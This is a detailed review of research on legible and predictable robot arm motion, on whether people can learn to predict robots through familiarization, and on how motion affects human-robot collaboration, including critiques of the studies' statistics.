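# Siddhartha Srinivasa on familiarization to robot motion and the effects of motion on human collaboration

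## Functional, predictable and legible motion

Motion planning is the part of robotics that works out how a robot gets from one posture to another. Most research in the field requires the robot to reach its goal without hitting anything. In the early 2010s, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan, working at Carnegie Mellon University, also considered how a person working beside the robot interprets its motion. Someone clearing a table with a robot arm, for example, watches the arm, guesses which glass it is going for and reaches for a different one. If the guess is late or wrong, the two get in each other's way, even if the arm avoids the furniture.

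Srinivasa and Dragan have tried both having people adapt to a robot's motion and having the robot plan its motion with an observer in mind. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) asked whether people can learn to predict a robot by watching it, partly because robots have trouble learning from human demonstrations how they ought to move. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) took the second approach and compared three kinds of arm motion while people filled tea orders with the robot. Both papers follow *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, in which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that robots must change how they plan motion if they are to work smoothly with people.

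Srinivasa moved to the University of Washington in 2017 and is a professor of computer science there. He became a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle investment firm, in 2025, according to the firm's *Sidd Srinivasa*. His University of Washington page lists "Legibility" among the algorithms he has designed. Dragan directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI. In *What to optimize for*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July 2025, she said her work on arm motion in graduate school gave her the idea that what to optimize is a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it. Two of the planners below illustrate this, since they run much the same optimisation on different quantities.

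The 2014 and 2015 experiments used HERB, a mobile robot with two arms, each with seven joints. According to GeekWire, the name is short for "Home Exploring Robot Butler".

### Two cups

In one example, the robot HERB faces two cups side by side and reaches for the one on the right.

Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions, and the planner takes no account of anyone watching. The arm may twist on its way, drift towards the left cup and come round to the right one only at the end. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects when the observer already knows the goal. Tell people that the robot wants the right cup and many will picture the hand going straight there. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Here the hand swings out further to the right than it needs to, so that the left cup soon stops looking like a candidate.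 (Predictable and legible motion also have to reach the cup without a collision. They add a requirement to functional motion and drop none.)

A robot that moves as expected makes its intentions clear when there is only one cup on the table, but not always when there are two. If the cups are close together, the direct paths to them start out much the same, and an observer who does not know the goal has to wait to see which cup the robot is reaching for. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) explain this conflict between moving as expected and making the goal clear by two opposite inferences that psychologists distinguish, one from a known goal to the action that would achieve it and the other from an action in progress to its goal. They compare the conflict to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand, with little effort,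 and take more trouble over a note that someone else has to read, so a friend who opened the diary would be surprised to find the careful handwriting in it.

### How each planner works

A planner represents each posture of the arm as seven joint angles, which define a point in a seven-dimensional space. A motion is a curve through that space from a start S to a goal G.

The functional planner searches for such a curve by growing a tree of postures from S. It repeatedly samples a random posture, finds the nearest posture already in the tree and tries to connect the two without a collision. The tree eventually reaches the goal, and the branch leading there is a usable path. Dragan and colleagues then shorten the path, which removes some of the detours, but the arm can still pass through odd postures and seem to head for the wrong cup until late in the movement.

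To plan predictable motion, the robot needs a model of what people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa borrow the principle of rational action from psychology, which holds that observers expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. They express efficiency as a cost C, and the planner looks for the path that minimises it. Their usual choice is the integral of squared velocity:

C = ½ ∫ |velocity|² dt

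When the duration is fixed, this cost penalises both detours and bursts of speed, so the lowest-cost motion without obstacles is a straight line at constant speed. The planner improves an initial trajectory in small steps, treating obstacles as penalties. However, "straight" can mean straight in the space of joint angles, in which case the hand may follow a curved path. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa warn that such lines could be far from predictable on a robot with a less humanlike arm.

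Legible motion needs a second model, of how an observer guesses the goal from the part of the movement seen so far. Dragan and Srinivasa build it from Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal G, once the hand has gone from S to some point Q, is proportional to the prior probability P(G) times the probability of seeing that stretch of movement if G were the goal. For the second factor they assume that observers find costly trajectories exponentially less likely, in proportion to exp(−C). They then ask what share of all the trajectories to G, weighted in this way, begins with the stretch already seen. Nobody can add up all those trajectories exactly, so they let the cheapest one stand in for the rest. The cost already spent between S and Q is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind, and it cancels. What remains is

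P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

where V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from the point in question. The exponent measures progress, that is, how much cheaper it has become to reach G since the start. It also follows that the observer in this model has no memory: only the present position of the hand counts, however it got there.

A motion's legibility score is the probability that this observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the path, with more weight on the start because any motion reveals its goal by the end. Each moment can be weighted, for example, by the time left in the movement. The planner starts with the predictable path and adjusts it to raise the score. The exaggerated sideways swing, which animators have long used on purpose, results from this optimisation and was not explicitly programmed.

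### A worked illustration

The arithmetic is easier to follow with path length as the cost instead of squared velocity. Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the true goal is at (3, 4), the other goal is at (−3, 4), and the priors are equal. Both goals are 5 units from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for both and only the remaining distances matter.

| Position of the hand | Distance travelled | Left to true goal | Left to other goal | Probability of true goal |
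|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 1), straight path | 1.25 | 3.75 | 4.80 | 74% |
| (0.95, 1.26), straight path | 1.58 | 3.42 | 4.80 | 80% |
| (1.5, 0.5), exaggerated path | 1.58 | 3.81 | 5.70 | 87% |

In the first row the true goal is nearer by 1.05 units, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.05)) gives about 74%. The exaggerated path runs straight to (1.5, 0.5) and then straight to the goal, which makes it about 8% longer than the direct route. It reaches 87% at its corner, but comparing that with 74% slightly overstates the benefit, because the hand has travelled further by then. After the same distance on the straight path the observer is at 80%, and the straight path also reaches 87% after about 2.05 units. In this example, exaggeration lets the observer guess the goal only a little earlier.

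It also depends on scale. Halving every distance in the example lowers the first and last figures to about 63% and 72%, because a shorter reach leaves less room for the two goals to differ in probability.

### Do people see it the same way?

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction in 2013 with 432 people recruited online, using videos of a dot, HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two neighbouring targets. Each path scored higher on either predictability or legibility. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

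The legible paths did produce earlier correct guesses. They averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed with accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. But the path accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people.

Predictability was the harder case. Participants rated the direct path as closer to their expectation by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference did not hold for HERB, for which the drawings were split between straight lines and curves. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach and got five different answers. One expected the robot to swing wide to keep its big hand from knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Everything in the two models depends on C, which differed among these people.

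### When exaggeration stops helping

The formula does not limit how far the robot can exaggerate its motion. In the worked illustration, a hand that moved a hundred units off to the right would leave the model's observer more than 99% sure of the true goal, because that goal would still be the nearer of the two. A real person would conclude that the robot had broken down or was reaching for neither cup. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and the squared-velocity cost, their optimiser can make a motion arbitrarily unpredictable. They therefore set an upper limit on C and let the planner exaggerate only within it.

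To decide where to set the ceiling, they showed people online a moving dot and collected 297 usable responses across seven versions of its path, from direct to wildly exaggerated. The legibility score rose until the ceiling reached 40, then levelled off. They had expected it to drop at the highest setting, 320, but it did not drop significantly. The answers at 320 looked odd, however, because people tended to guess either at the very start or only at the end. So they ran a follow-up in which 90 people saw the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was higher at 40 than at either extreme, and people who saw the 320 version believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. On this evidence, too much exaggeration does confuse observers, though this became clear only when they were asked how confident they were.

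Later work raised the possibility that exaggeration does not help. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, cite a study in which straight motions conveyed intent better than curved ones. In that study, *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, with a row of cups, ten of which were possible targets. Participants swung a pointer towards the cup they thought the arm was heading for. On average, they answered fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at its target, and next fastest when the path was curved but the hand still pointed at the target.

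That is weaker evidence against exaggeration than the citation suggests. The pairwise tests found no significant difference between the straight and curved pointing paths. The curves were also made by hand, inspired by the 2013 work, so the study did not test the legibility planner's output. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the number of cups explains the result, because a swing to the right rules out the left cup when there are only two, but points at a neighbouring cup in a row of ten. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which Dragan and Srinivasa found that the most legible path to a goal in the middle of a row is the predictable one.

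Another result from the Baxter study may matter more for the planners above. The least legible path was the shortest one in joint angles, on which the hand often overshot the cup and came back. A motion that is efficient for the motors can therefore look inefficient to a person watching.

In an experiment by Kebüde and colleagues, exaggerating a simulated arm's motion made its target harder to identify. The scene had only two objects, so crowding cannot explain the result. Thirty people watched videos of the arm and stopped each video when they could name the target. With no added cue, they needed about 53% of the video, counting a wrong guess as the full length. Exaggeration alone raised that to 63%. When the arm also changed the way it grasped the object, the figure fell to 49%, and adding a slower movement and an earlier opening of the hand lowered it to 44%. The researchers partly attributed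 the poor result for exaggeration to the flat screen, which gave a poor sense of depth from a single viewpoint, and to having exaggerated in only one direction. Before building the simulation, they had asked fourteen people to make their own reaching as clear as they could by motion alone. Few exaggerated noticeably, but the average reaching time rose from 650 to 750 milliseconds, and many people changed their grip.

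## Can people learn to predict a robot by watching it?

People differ in how they expect HERB to reach, so no single cost C can match everyone's expectations. The usual remedy in 2014 was to have the robot learn from demonstrations. A person shows the robot the motion they expect, for instance by guiding the arm by hand, and an algorithm works out how to move similarly in other situations. Dragan and Srinivasa pointed out that the computation becomes intractable when the arm has many joints, and that people without training find it hard to give good demonstrations.

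In familiarization, the person does the learning instead of the robot. The robot shows the person how it moves in different situations, and the person learns to predict it. Researchers often let participants watch a robot before an experiment, on the assumption that this adjusts their expectations. People have adapted to stranger things, and some have learned to take in visual information through the tongue. But a space of motions too complex for a learning algorithm might also be too complex for a person.

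Researchers still pursue the usual approach, in which the robot learns what people expect. In her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan also had HERB learn from up to six expert demonstrations of a pointing gesture. The robot then reproduced other demonstrations of the gesture more closely than a default method did, but this is far from a general model of what people expect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes treating the motions a person would choose or endorse as evidence of what that person finds predictable. The robot would then refine this estimate using small corrections made while it moves, rather than full demonstrations, which can take a lot of effort and may not suit its body.

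### Thirteen videos of a bottle

Dragan and Srinivasa chose conditions that favour learning. HERB performed one task, reaching with its right arm for a bottle on a table, and its planner used the squared-velocity cost. The bottle could be at any of 15 grid points spaced 15 centimetres apart. The researchers told participants to try to learn how the robot moves and showed them videos of 13 of these reaches, starting with the simplest.

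Participants took the same six-item test before and after the familiarization videos. Each item began with a picture of HERB in its starting posture and the bottle in place. Participants spent a minute imagining the reach and described it. Then they watched three clips, only one of which showed the planner's motion for that situation, and chose the one that matched their expectation, or "none". The three motions differed by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or the elbow, so the test did not depend on spotting subtle differences. Nobody told the participants which answers were right.

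The test had two items at each of three levels:

- Level 1 repeated reaches from the training videos.
- Level 2 kept a bottle position from the training videos but changed the arm's starting posture or added an obstacle.
- Level 3 put the bottle at the two grid points that the training videos left out.

In the first experiment, 25 people recruited online raised their accuracy from 62% to 77% (p = 0.0035), or slightly less than one more correct answer per person. Guessing among the three videos would give 33%, so people found the motion fairly predictable before any training, which is why Dragan and Srinivasa call it "moderately natural". Accuracy after training was highest at Level 1, at 84%, so people still missed about one in six of the reaches they had just watched. Their ratings of how expected, predictable and surprising each motion was also improved, and correlated closely with accuracy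 (r = 0.73).

Dragan and Srinivasa also conclude that familiarization can generalise poorly, because accuracy did not rise at Level 3. They relied on this conclusion when they left Level 3 out of a later experiment on how close people would stand to HERB. But the evidence for poor generalisation is thin. They found no significant interaction between training and level, so their analysis gives no good reason to think the gain differed between levels. Each level had only 50 answers before training and 50 after. If those answers were independent, the margin of error on the gain at a single level would be about 18 percentage points either way, more than the overall gain of 15. Level 3 also had only two bottle positions, both at the limits of the task.

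Some of the overall gain could come from practice, because everyone took the test twice with the videos in between, and no comparison group took it twice without them. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the first test may also have inflated the effect by drawing people's attention to the situations that would come up again.

### A less natural motion

For the second experiment they made HERB move in a way that people would find harder to anticipate. The original cost treats all joints alike. The new one gives each joint i its own weight w:

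C_W = ∫ Σ wᵢ · (velocity of joint i)² dt

The researchers set low weights for the shoulder joints and high ones for the wrist, so the planner used the shoulder more and the wrist less. People do the opposite when they reach.

Suppose the arm has to turn 10 degrees in total, split in any way between the shoulder and wrist. With equal weights, the planner turns each joint 5 degrees. With invented weights of 1 for the shoulder and 4 for the wrist, it turns the shoulder 8 degrees and the wrist 2. The weights affect the motion only when the arm has to get around something, such as the table, or can finish in more than one posture. Between two fixed postures with nothing in the way, a straight line in joint angles is optimal whatever the weights.

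The 24 participants chose correctly 34% of the time before training, about the level of chance, and 48% of the time afterward (p = 0.0084). Dragan and Srinivasa had included the original, more natural trajectory among the wrong answers wherever it differed enough from the new one. On those items, the share of people choosing the true motion rose from 29% to 43%. But even after 13 videos of HERB moving only in the new way, slightly more people (48%) chose the more natural motion.

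Training added 15 percentage points for the more natural motion and 14 for the less natural one, so people seem to have learned about as much in both cases. The more natural motion started 28 points higher, so the less natural motion still ended up less predictable. Analysing the two experiments together, Dragan and Srinivasa found effects of naturalness and of training, but report no interaction between the two. They summarise the results by saying that the usefulness of familiarization depends on how natural the motion is, but the experiments do not show that people are worse at learning less natural motion.

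Even the comparison of final scores is somewhat uneven. The natural trajectory was the right answer in the first experiment but often a tempting wrong answer in the second, which alone would make the second test harder.

### Do more examples help?

Dragan and Srinivasa then tested whether 13 videos had been too few. They placed the bottle at additional points on a finer grid and recruited three groups of 25 people, who trained on 13, 21 or 29 videos of the less natural motion. They showed the additional videos after the original ones, in case changing the order made a difference.

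Showing people more videos did not help. According to figures in Dragan's thesis, accuracy appears to have risen from 34% to 49% with 13 videos, from 38% to 49% with 21, and from 31% to 38% with 29. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that familiarization can saturate. The group with 29 videos did especially badly on reaches it had already seen, so they suggest that people who see many examples may form a general idea of the motion that is less accurate than their memory of particular cases. The new examples may also have been confusing. Fatigue is another possibility, since the study with 13 videos already took 50 minutes on average.

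The drop may not have been real. The difference between the groups was significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.03) but only marginal in an analysis of variance (p = 0.07), and Dragan and Srinivasa say that someone should check whether it arose by chance. The regression also seems to include answers from before the training, because it covered 876 answers, the number that 73 people would give over two tests of six items. If so, it tested whether the groups differed overall, and the group with 29 videos appears to have been the weakest before it saw any. Testing whether more examples make people learn less would require testing for an interaction between training and the number of examples, and Dragan and Srinivasa report no such test.

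The plateau between 13 and 21 videos is easier to believe because a similar pattern appears in *Do You See what I See?* (2020), an experiment on whether people can work out what robots perceive and use that to predict their actions. On the first trial, 26% of predictions were correct. This rose to 64% on the second and then stayed between 69% and 75% through the fifth. People corrected their first assumptions quickly, and further observation did little to improve their predictions.

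### Showing what the robot would not do

The 2014 follow-up added bottle positions on the same table as the old ones, so the new videos may have shown people little they had not already seen. Choosing better examples might help people more than adding more of them.

Variation theory, an account of classroom learning, holds that people grasp a concept by seeing some of its features vary while others stay fixed. It recommends repetition, then contrast with examples that fall outside the concept, then generalisation to cases that differ in superficial details. Horter, Glassman and colleagues point out in *Varying How We Teach* (2023) that familiarization includes repetition and generalisation but leaves out contrast. Participants in the 2014 study never saw a motion labelled as wrong.

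Horter and colleagues tested this with a Franka Panda robot arm and three planners. One planner produced natural motion. The other two turned the joints one at a time, one starting at the wrist and the other at the shoulder. In each test item, participants had to pick out the wrist-first motion, and the wrong answers came from the other two planners. Before the test, one group watched 14 wrist-first reaches. A second group watched seven, each next to the shoulder-first version, with the correct one labeled. A third group had no training.

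The untrained group was right 2% of the time, because its members nearly always chose the natural motion. Familiarization raised accuracy to 52%, and contrast raised it to 70%. This is better evidence that familiarization works than the 2014 experiments provide, because this study had an untrained group and nobody took the test beforehand. The result also goes against Horter and colleagues' own remark that familiarization no longer helped in 2014 once the motion became less human-like, though it still helped by 14 points then.

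How much people learned is less clear. Someone who had learned only that this robot does not move naturally, and who then guessed between the other two motions, wrist-first and shoulder-first, would score 50%. The familiarization group may have learned no more than that. The contrast group had practised choosing between those two motions, so its advantage might shrink if the test included wrong motions it had never seen.

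The advantage was largest in new situations, with 72% correct compared with 50% for familiarization (p = 0.01). Across all situations it was not significant (p = 0.08). Both p-values correspond to one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Horter and colleagues call the study preliminary, which is reasonable with about 20 people in each group.

A related idea did worse in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon thesis. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots choose their routes on a grid. One group explained what was wrong with an incorrect route and then corrected it, another predicted the route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only predicted it. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. On a second test, 24 to 36 hours later, the two groups that gave explanations had improved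 slightly and the control group had got worse, which Narayan interprets as better retention. But only 30 people returned for that test, and the differences were far from significant.

### Choosing situations that reveal the objective

Wrong examples are one way to make training more informative. Another is to pick situations in which the robot's behaviour reveals its objective. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) took this approach with a simulated self-driving car. The car's objective was a weighted sum of features such as its distance from other cars, its acceleration and how much it turned. On an empty road the car drives in much the same way whatever the weights, so an observer learns little. If it speeds up to merge in front of another car, the observer learns something about how it trades safety against progress.

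The algorithm needs a model of the learner to choose examples. Huang and colleagues assumed that a person starts with many candidate sets of weights and, after each example, rules out those that would have made the car drive differently. A perfect observer could rule out a candidate on the slightest difference, and the algorithm designed for such an observer chose only one example. Real people cannot see differences that small, so the model that worked best kept any candidate whose path was close enough to the one on the screen, and it required more examples.

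They tested these models on 161 people, who had to recognise the car's driving style in new situations. The number of examples people saw did not correlate with their performance (r = 0.03), which fits the 2014 plateau. People taught using the best model of an imperfect observer did better than those taught using a model of a perfect observer (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those shown random examples (p = 0.23).

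Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in people's mistakes. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. In such cases they did worse than people who had seen neither. When the algorithm also had to cover each of the car's strategies, its examples beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Covering the strategies with randomly chosen examples was not enough. This may apply to HERB too, because a well-spaced grid of bottle positions covers the table but not necessarily the different ways the arm can move.

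### Adapting the examples to the learner

Everyone in a 2014 training group saw the same videos, regardless of what they had understood so far. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a research group at Carnegie Mellon instead chose each demonstration to rule out wrong beliefs that the learner was likely to hold at that point. This improved people's understanding of later concepts but worsened their understanding of earlier ones, perhaps because the lessons moved on too fast.

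Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests during the teaching. One of their tasks involved a delivery robot that receives a penalty for each step and an additional penalty for mud. If the robot takes a two-step detour around the mud, the mud penalty must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it drives through mud when the way around is four steps longer, the mud penalty can be no larger than the penalty for four steps. The teaching program keeps many estimates of what the learner believes the penalties are, and updates them after each demonstration and each answer. When an answer is wrong, the program picks another demonstration to correct that mistake and tests the learner again.

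Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the lesson, with 68 people in each group. They measured regret, meaning how much worse a person's predicted route was than the robot's best route. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations fixed in advance and 0.24 with the full adaptive version, a reduction of 43% (p = 0.027). The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in both groups, so the improvement did not come from more material. Most of the improvement came from the harder of two tasks. The third version, with tests and feedback but no additional demonstrations, averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the groups, despite the difference in regret.

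*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), describes a method that also selects demonstrations based on what the user currently believes about the agent's reward.

It is unclear how well these findings would transfer to HERB. The car's objective had five weights and the delivery robot's had three, and Lee and colleagues told participants beforehand which features counted, so the learner only had to find out how much each one mattered. Narayan's participants seem to have approached the problem this way, since 15 of the 25 who gave explanations mostly reasoned about costs and rewards. Someone watching HERB isn't given a list of features and has to work out what its seven-joint arm is minimising from the way it moves.

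Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, did use a physical arm, but people learned by steering it. The user pushes a joystick, and the robot infers which object the user wants, then helps with the reach. This reverses the legibility problem, because the robot is now the observer. As with legible robot motion, exaggerated inputs are clearer than direct ones when two objects are close together. The robot teaches users to exaggerate by moving the arm along the path that would have made their goal clearest, while limiting how far it departs from the most efficient way to finish the task.

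Twenty-seven people each tried this method, written instructions or trial and error. The people the robot guided were the most likely to finish with fewer joystick inputs than average. They did better than the trial-and-error group in all three arrangements of the objects, and better than the written-instructions group in two. The guided group also did best with a deliberately odd convention, in which small side-to-side movements meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "fetch the soup can". Eight of the nine guided people learned it within one or two attempts. The ninth kept pushing against the robot to cancel its guidance.

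When the objects were moved to a new layout, however, people's inputs became only 2% to 4% clearer, whichever method they had used. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that people may have seen no reason to exaggerate, because the robot had stopped helping during that part of the test.

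## How motion affects coordination in a shared task

In familiarization the person adapts to the robot, but in their 2015 experiment Dragan and colleagues had HERB adapt its motion to the person. They measured whether people working beside HERB could start their own part of the task sooner. Until then, they had tested their planners with online videos, where the viewers' only task was to guess.

### Filling tea orders

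Participants worked with HERB in an imaginary coffee shop. HERB fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the ingredients for that cup from colour-coded bins. Both put their items on a tray and went on to the next order. Nobody told the participant which cup was coming, so they could start early only by working it out from the arm's motion. HERB did not respond to the participant. The researchers fixed the cup positions and the sequence in advance, partly because the functional planner can produce a very different path if a cup moves slightly.

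Each round had four orders, but only the third was a real test of the motions. Participants knew that HERB would take the two cups in front first and then the two at the back. In the second and fourth orders, only one cup remained in the row, so they didn't have to guess which one HERB would take. In the first order they had to guess, but the cups stood so far apart that even a direct reach revealed the goal early. The cups in the third order were closer together and further from the robot, which made direct reaches ambiguous. By then people had also seen HERB fill two orders with the same kind of motion, so the motion was less likely to surprise them.

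Eighteen people from the local community, aged 18 to 61, completed one round with each motion. The researchers balanced the order of the motions across the group. They referred to the motions only as three "programs" so that participants would not look for differences in how the arm moved. Coordination time ran from the start of the robot's movement until the person named the right colour or began reaching for the right ingredients, whichever came first. Total task time ran until the last ingredient touched the tray.

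### Earlier guesses

In the third order, legible motion cut coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Functional motion was far slower than either. One participant called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up with the robot. In the first order, legible and predictable motion did not differ, as one would expect from the planners' model of an observer when the direct path is already clear.

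The benefit was harder to see in total task time. Functional motion was again clearly the slowest, but the difference between legible and predictable motion was not significant (p = .27). People took slightly longer to gather the ingredients when the motion was legible. The videos showed that some of them guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had gained. Legible motion is supposed to make people confident as well as quick, but these people were not fully confident.

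Faster participants would not necessarily have made the team faster, either. Dragan and colleagues report that HERB took longer to do its part of the task than the participants took to do theirs, so someone who had the ingredients on the tray early would still have had to wait for the cup.

Even so, p = .27 is poor evidence that the two motions were equally fast. Fifteen of the 18 people had a lower total task time with legible motion. If the motion made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (p ≈ .008 on a two-sided sign test). A sign test ignores the size of the differences, so a few people who lost a lot of time could have cancelled out many small gains. The two results may also differ because of how the researchers seem to have analysed the data.

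### Eighteen people or 54?

Dragan and colleagues describe a repeated-measures analysis of variance, the standard method when the same people go through every condition. The numbers they report fit a different calculation. They give F(2, 51) = 52.06 for coordination time and F(2, 51) = 32.59 for total task time, where 51 is the number of degrees of freedom left for estimating random variation. Fifty-four independent observations in three groups leave 54 − 3 = 51. Eighteen people measured three times each would normally leave (18 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 34. The reported shares of variance explained also fit, because with 54 independent observations

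R² = 2F / (2F + 51)

and this gives .67 and .56, the two values in the paper.

Treating the observations as independent usually makes a comparison like this one more cautious, because it counts lasting differences between people as noise. Some people are quick and others slow whatever the robot does. A repeated-measures analysis removes those differences by comparing each person with themselves.

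Suppose three people take 4, 6 and 8 seconds with predictable motion and 3.2, 5 and 6.8 seconds with legible motion, so each is about a second faster with legible motion. A test that treats the six times as coming from six different people compares that one-second gain with a spread of several seconds between people and shows no significant difference (p ≈ .55). A test on the difference within each person gives p ≈ .01.

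The correct analysis loses some power because it has fewer degrees of freedom, and it would gain little if people's times with one motion were barely correlated with their times with another. That seems unlikely here, so the evidence for the 33% reduction is probably stronger than p = .01 implies, and the finding of no difference in total task time is probably less secure than p = .27 implies.

### What the design favours

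The gap between functional motion and the other two types is probably wider than it would be in ordinary use. The functional planner samples postures at random, so it finds a different path each time it runs. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of paths for each situation and used the one with the lowest legibility score, because they wanted to study paths that accidentally mislead people. This is a reasonable way to show that functional motion can harm coordination, but it is less useful for estimating how much harm it does on average.

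The comparison between legible and predictable motion also left out the extra speed or time that a legible path would require of the robot, measuring only how the path helped the person. The researchers gave all the trajectories the same duration so that differences in speed would not distort coordination time. But a legible path is longer, so the hand has to move faster to arrive at the same moment. In the worked illustration with two goals, the exaggerated path was about 8% longer than the direct one, so the hand would have to move about 8% faster on average. A robot already moving as fast as it safely can would arrive later instead.

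Other design choices worked against legible motion, if they had any effect. Everyone began with a practice round in which HERB moved predictably, which helped lead them to expect that motion. The cups also came in the same order in all three test rounds. One man noticed this and guessed almost immediately in his last round, which happened to use functional motion. His early guesses made functional motion look slightly better than it was.

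All the evidence for the 33% benefit comes from one arrangement of cups, with one path for each kind of motion. Testing more people would give a better estimate of the benefit in that arrangement, but would not show how much it varies between arrangements. It almost certainly does vary, since it was absent in the first order.

### When people can afford to wait

In the tea task, people have nothing to do until they make a guess, so guessing early helps. In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues tested legible motion in a task where speed turned out to matter less to people. A student picked up a cup from the left or right of a table, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to pour into, and the student had to pour into the same bin. Eighteen students worked with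 both legible and predictable motion. They also worked with two versions of the robot, one that recognised which cup the student was reaching for and one that noticed only after the cup was gone.

Students gave the robot higher ratings for fluency, contribution, capability and legibility when its motion was legible. Fourteen of them thought that one of the four programs was clearly the best, and about 11 of those 14 picked one with legible motion. However, the effect on how soon they started moving towards a bin was only marginal (F(1, 17) = 3.18, p < .09). (The 17 is what one would expect from 18 people compared with themselves.)

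Chang and colleagues noticed that many students timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's instead of trying to finish quickly. A student who knew the bin early might have waited to move the cup, and the researchers would have recorded a late guess because they timed guesses by when the cup first moved. In the tea study, people could end the timing by saying the colour aloud. The marginal result may reflect this difference in measurement as much as a weaker effect of legible motion. Legible motion may also matter less to people who are in no hurry.

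People who supervise a robot can wait even longer. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, and to take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they saw fit. Each person supervised 64 attempts. The arm was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of them, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately illegible (it first headed for holes it was not going to use). Ten people took part in each of the six conditions.

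The researchers expected legible motion to help people predict whether the robot would succeed, but found that legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a failure or corrected an attempt that would have worked. The robot's competence did affect these errors. People missed 11% of the less competent robot's failures and interfered unnecessarily in 2% of its successful attempts. For the more competent robot, the figures were 3% and 10%.

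With ten people per condition, Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect, as they acknowledge. There are also reasons to expect little effect in this task. When people stepped in, on average only 4% to 16% of the arm's path remained with legible motion, and 5% to 14% with predictable motion. By then any path has revealed its goal, so an early hint would help little. Half of the planned failures were also near misses, in which the arm put the shape down close to the right hole. Legible motion helps an observer tell one hole from another, but it was not designed to show that the robot will miss by a few centimetres.

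Their tests of when people intervened have a statistical problem that runs in the opposite direction from the one in the tea study. They treated nearly 2,000 corrections as independent, although each person made many of them and worked under only one condition. Someone who habitually steps in late then counts dozens of times as evidence about that condition, which makes p-values too small. (Their tests of missed and unnecessary corrections used one rate per person and avoid this.)

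Three of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), with data from 120 people. They trained a model to predict when someone would step in, using seven features of the robot's motion, and then removed the features one at a time. The predictions got worse without some measures of efficiency and direction. They do not report that removing legibility made the predictions worse. This does not retest the 2025 result, since a model can do without one feature if the others carry similar information.

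In Keenan and Dessing's *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), people in virtual reality took a peg from a robot arm. The peg turned to a new angle, which people had to match to within 10 degrees to pick it up. It finished turning before the arm set off, halfway through the arm's movement, or only at the end. The arm then held the peg out for just 550 milliseconds, to discourage people from waiting for it to stop before they moved. People performed better when they could see the required angle earlier. This supports the assumption behind legible motion, that earlier information helps people act, but the experiment didn't test legible motion itself because no planner exaggerated the arm's movement.

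### What the person needs to find out

An early hint also has to be about something the person does not already know. In a corridor, a robot's destination is obvious, but an oncoming pedestrian wants to know which side it will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One made its destination clear, three signalled a passing side, and one used no legible motion.

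The researchers calculated how early in each encounter the two settled on courses that would take them past each other at a comfortable distance, at least 0.8 metres apart. They measured this as the time remaining until the two were closest. With no legibility it was 0.28 seconds. Signalling the destination was no better, at 0.08 seconds, while the versions that signalled a side gave between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds. One of those versions picked its side at random and still gave 1.22 seconds, so the gain did not depend on choosing the side that people preferred.

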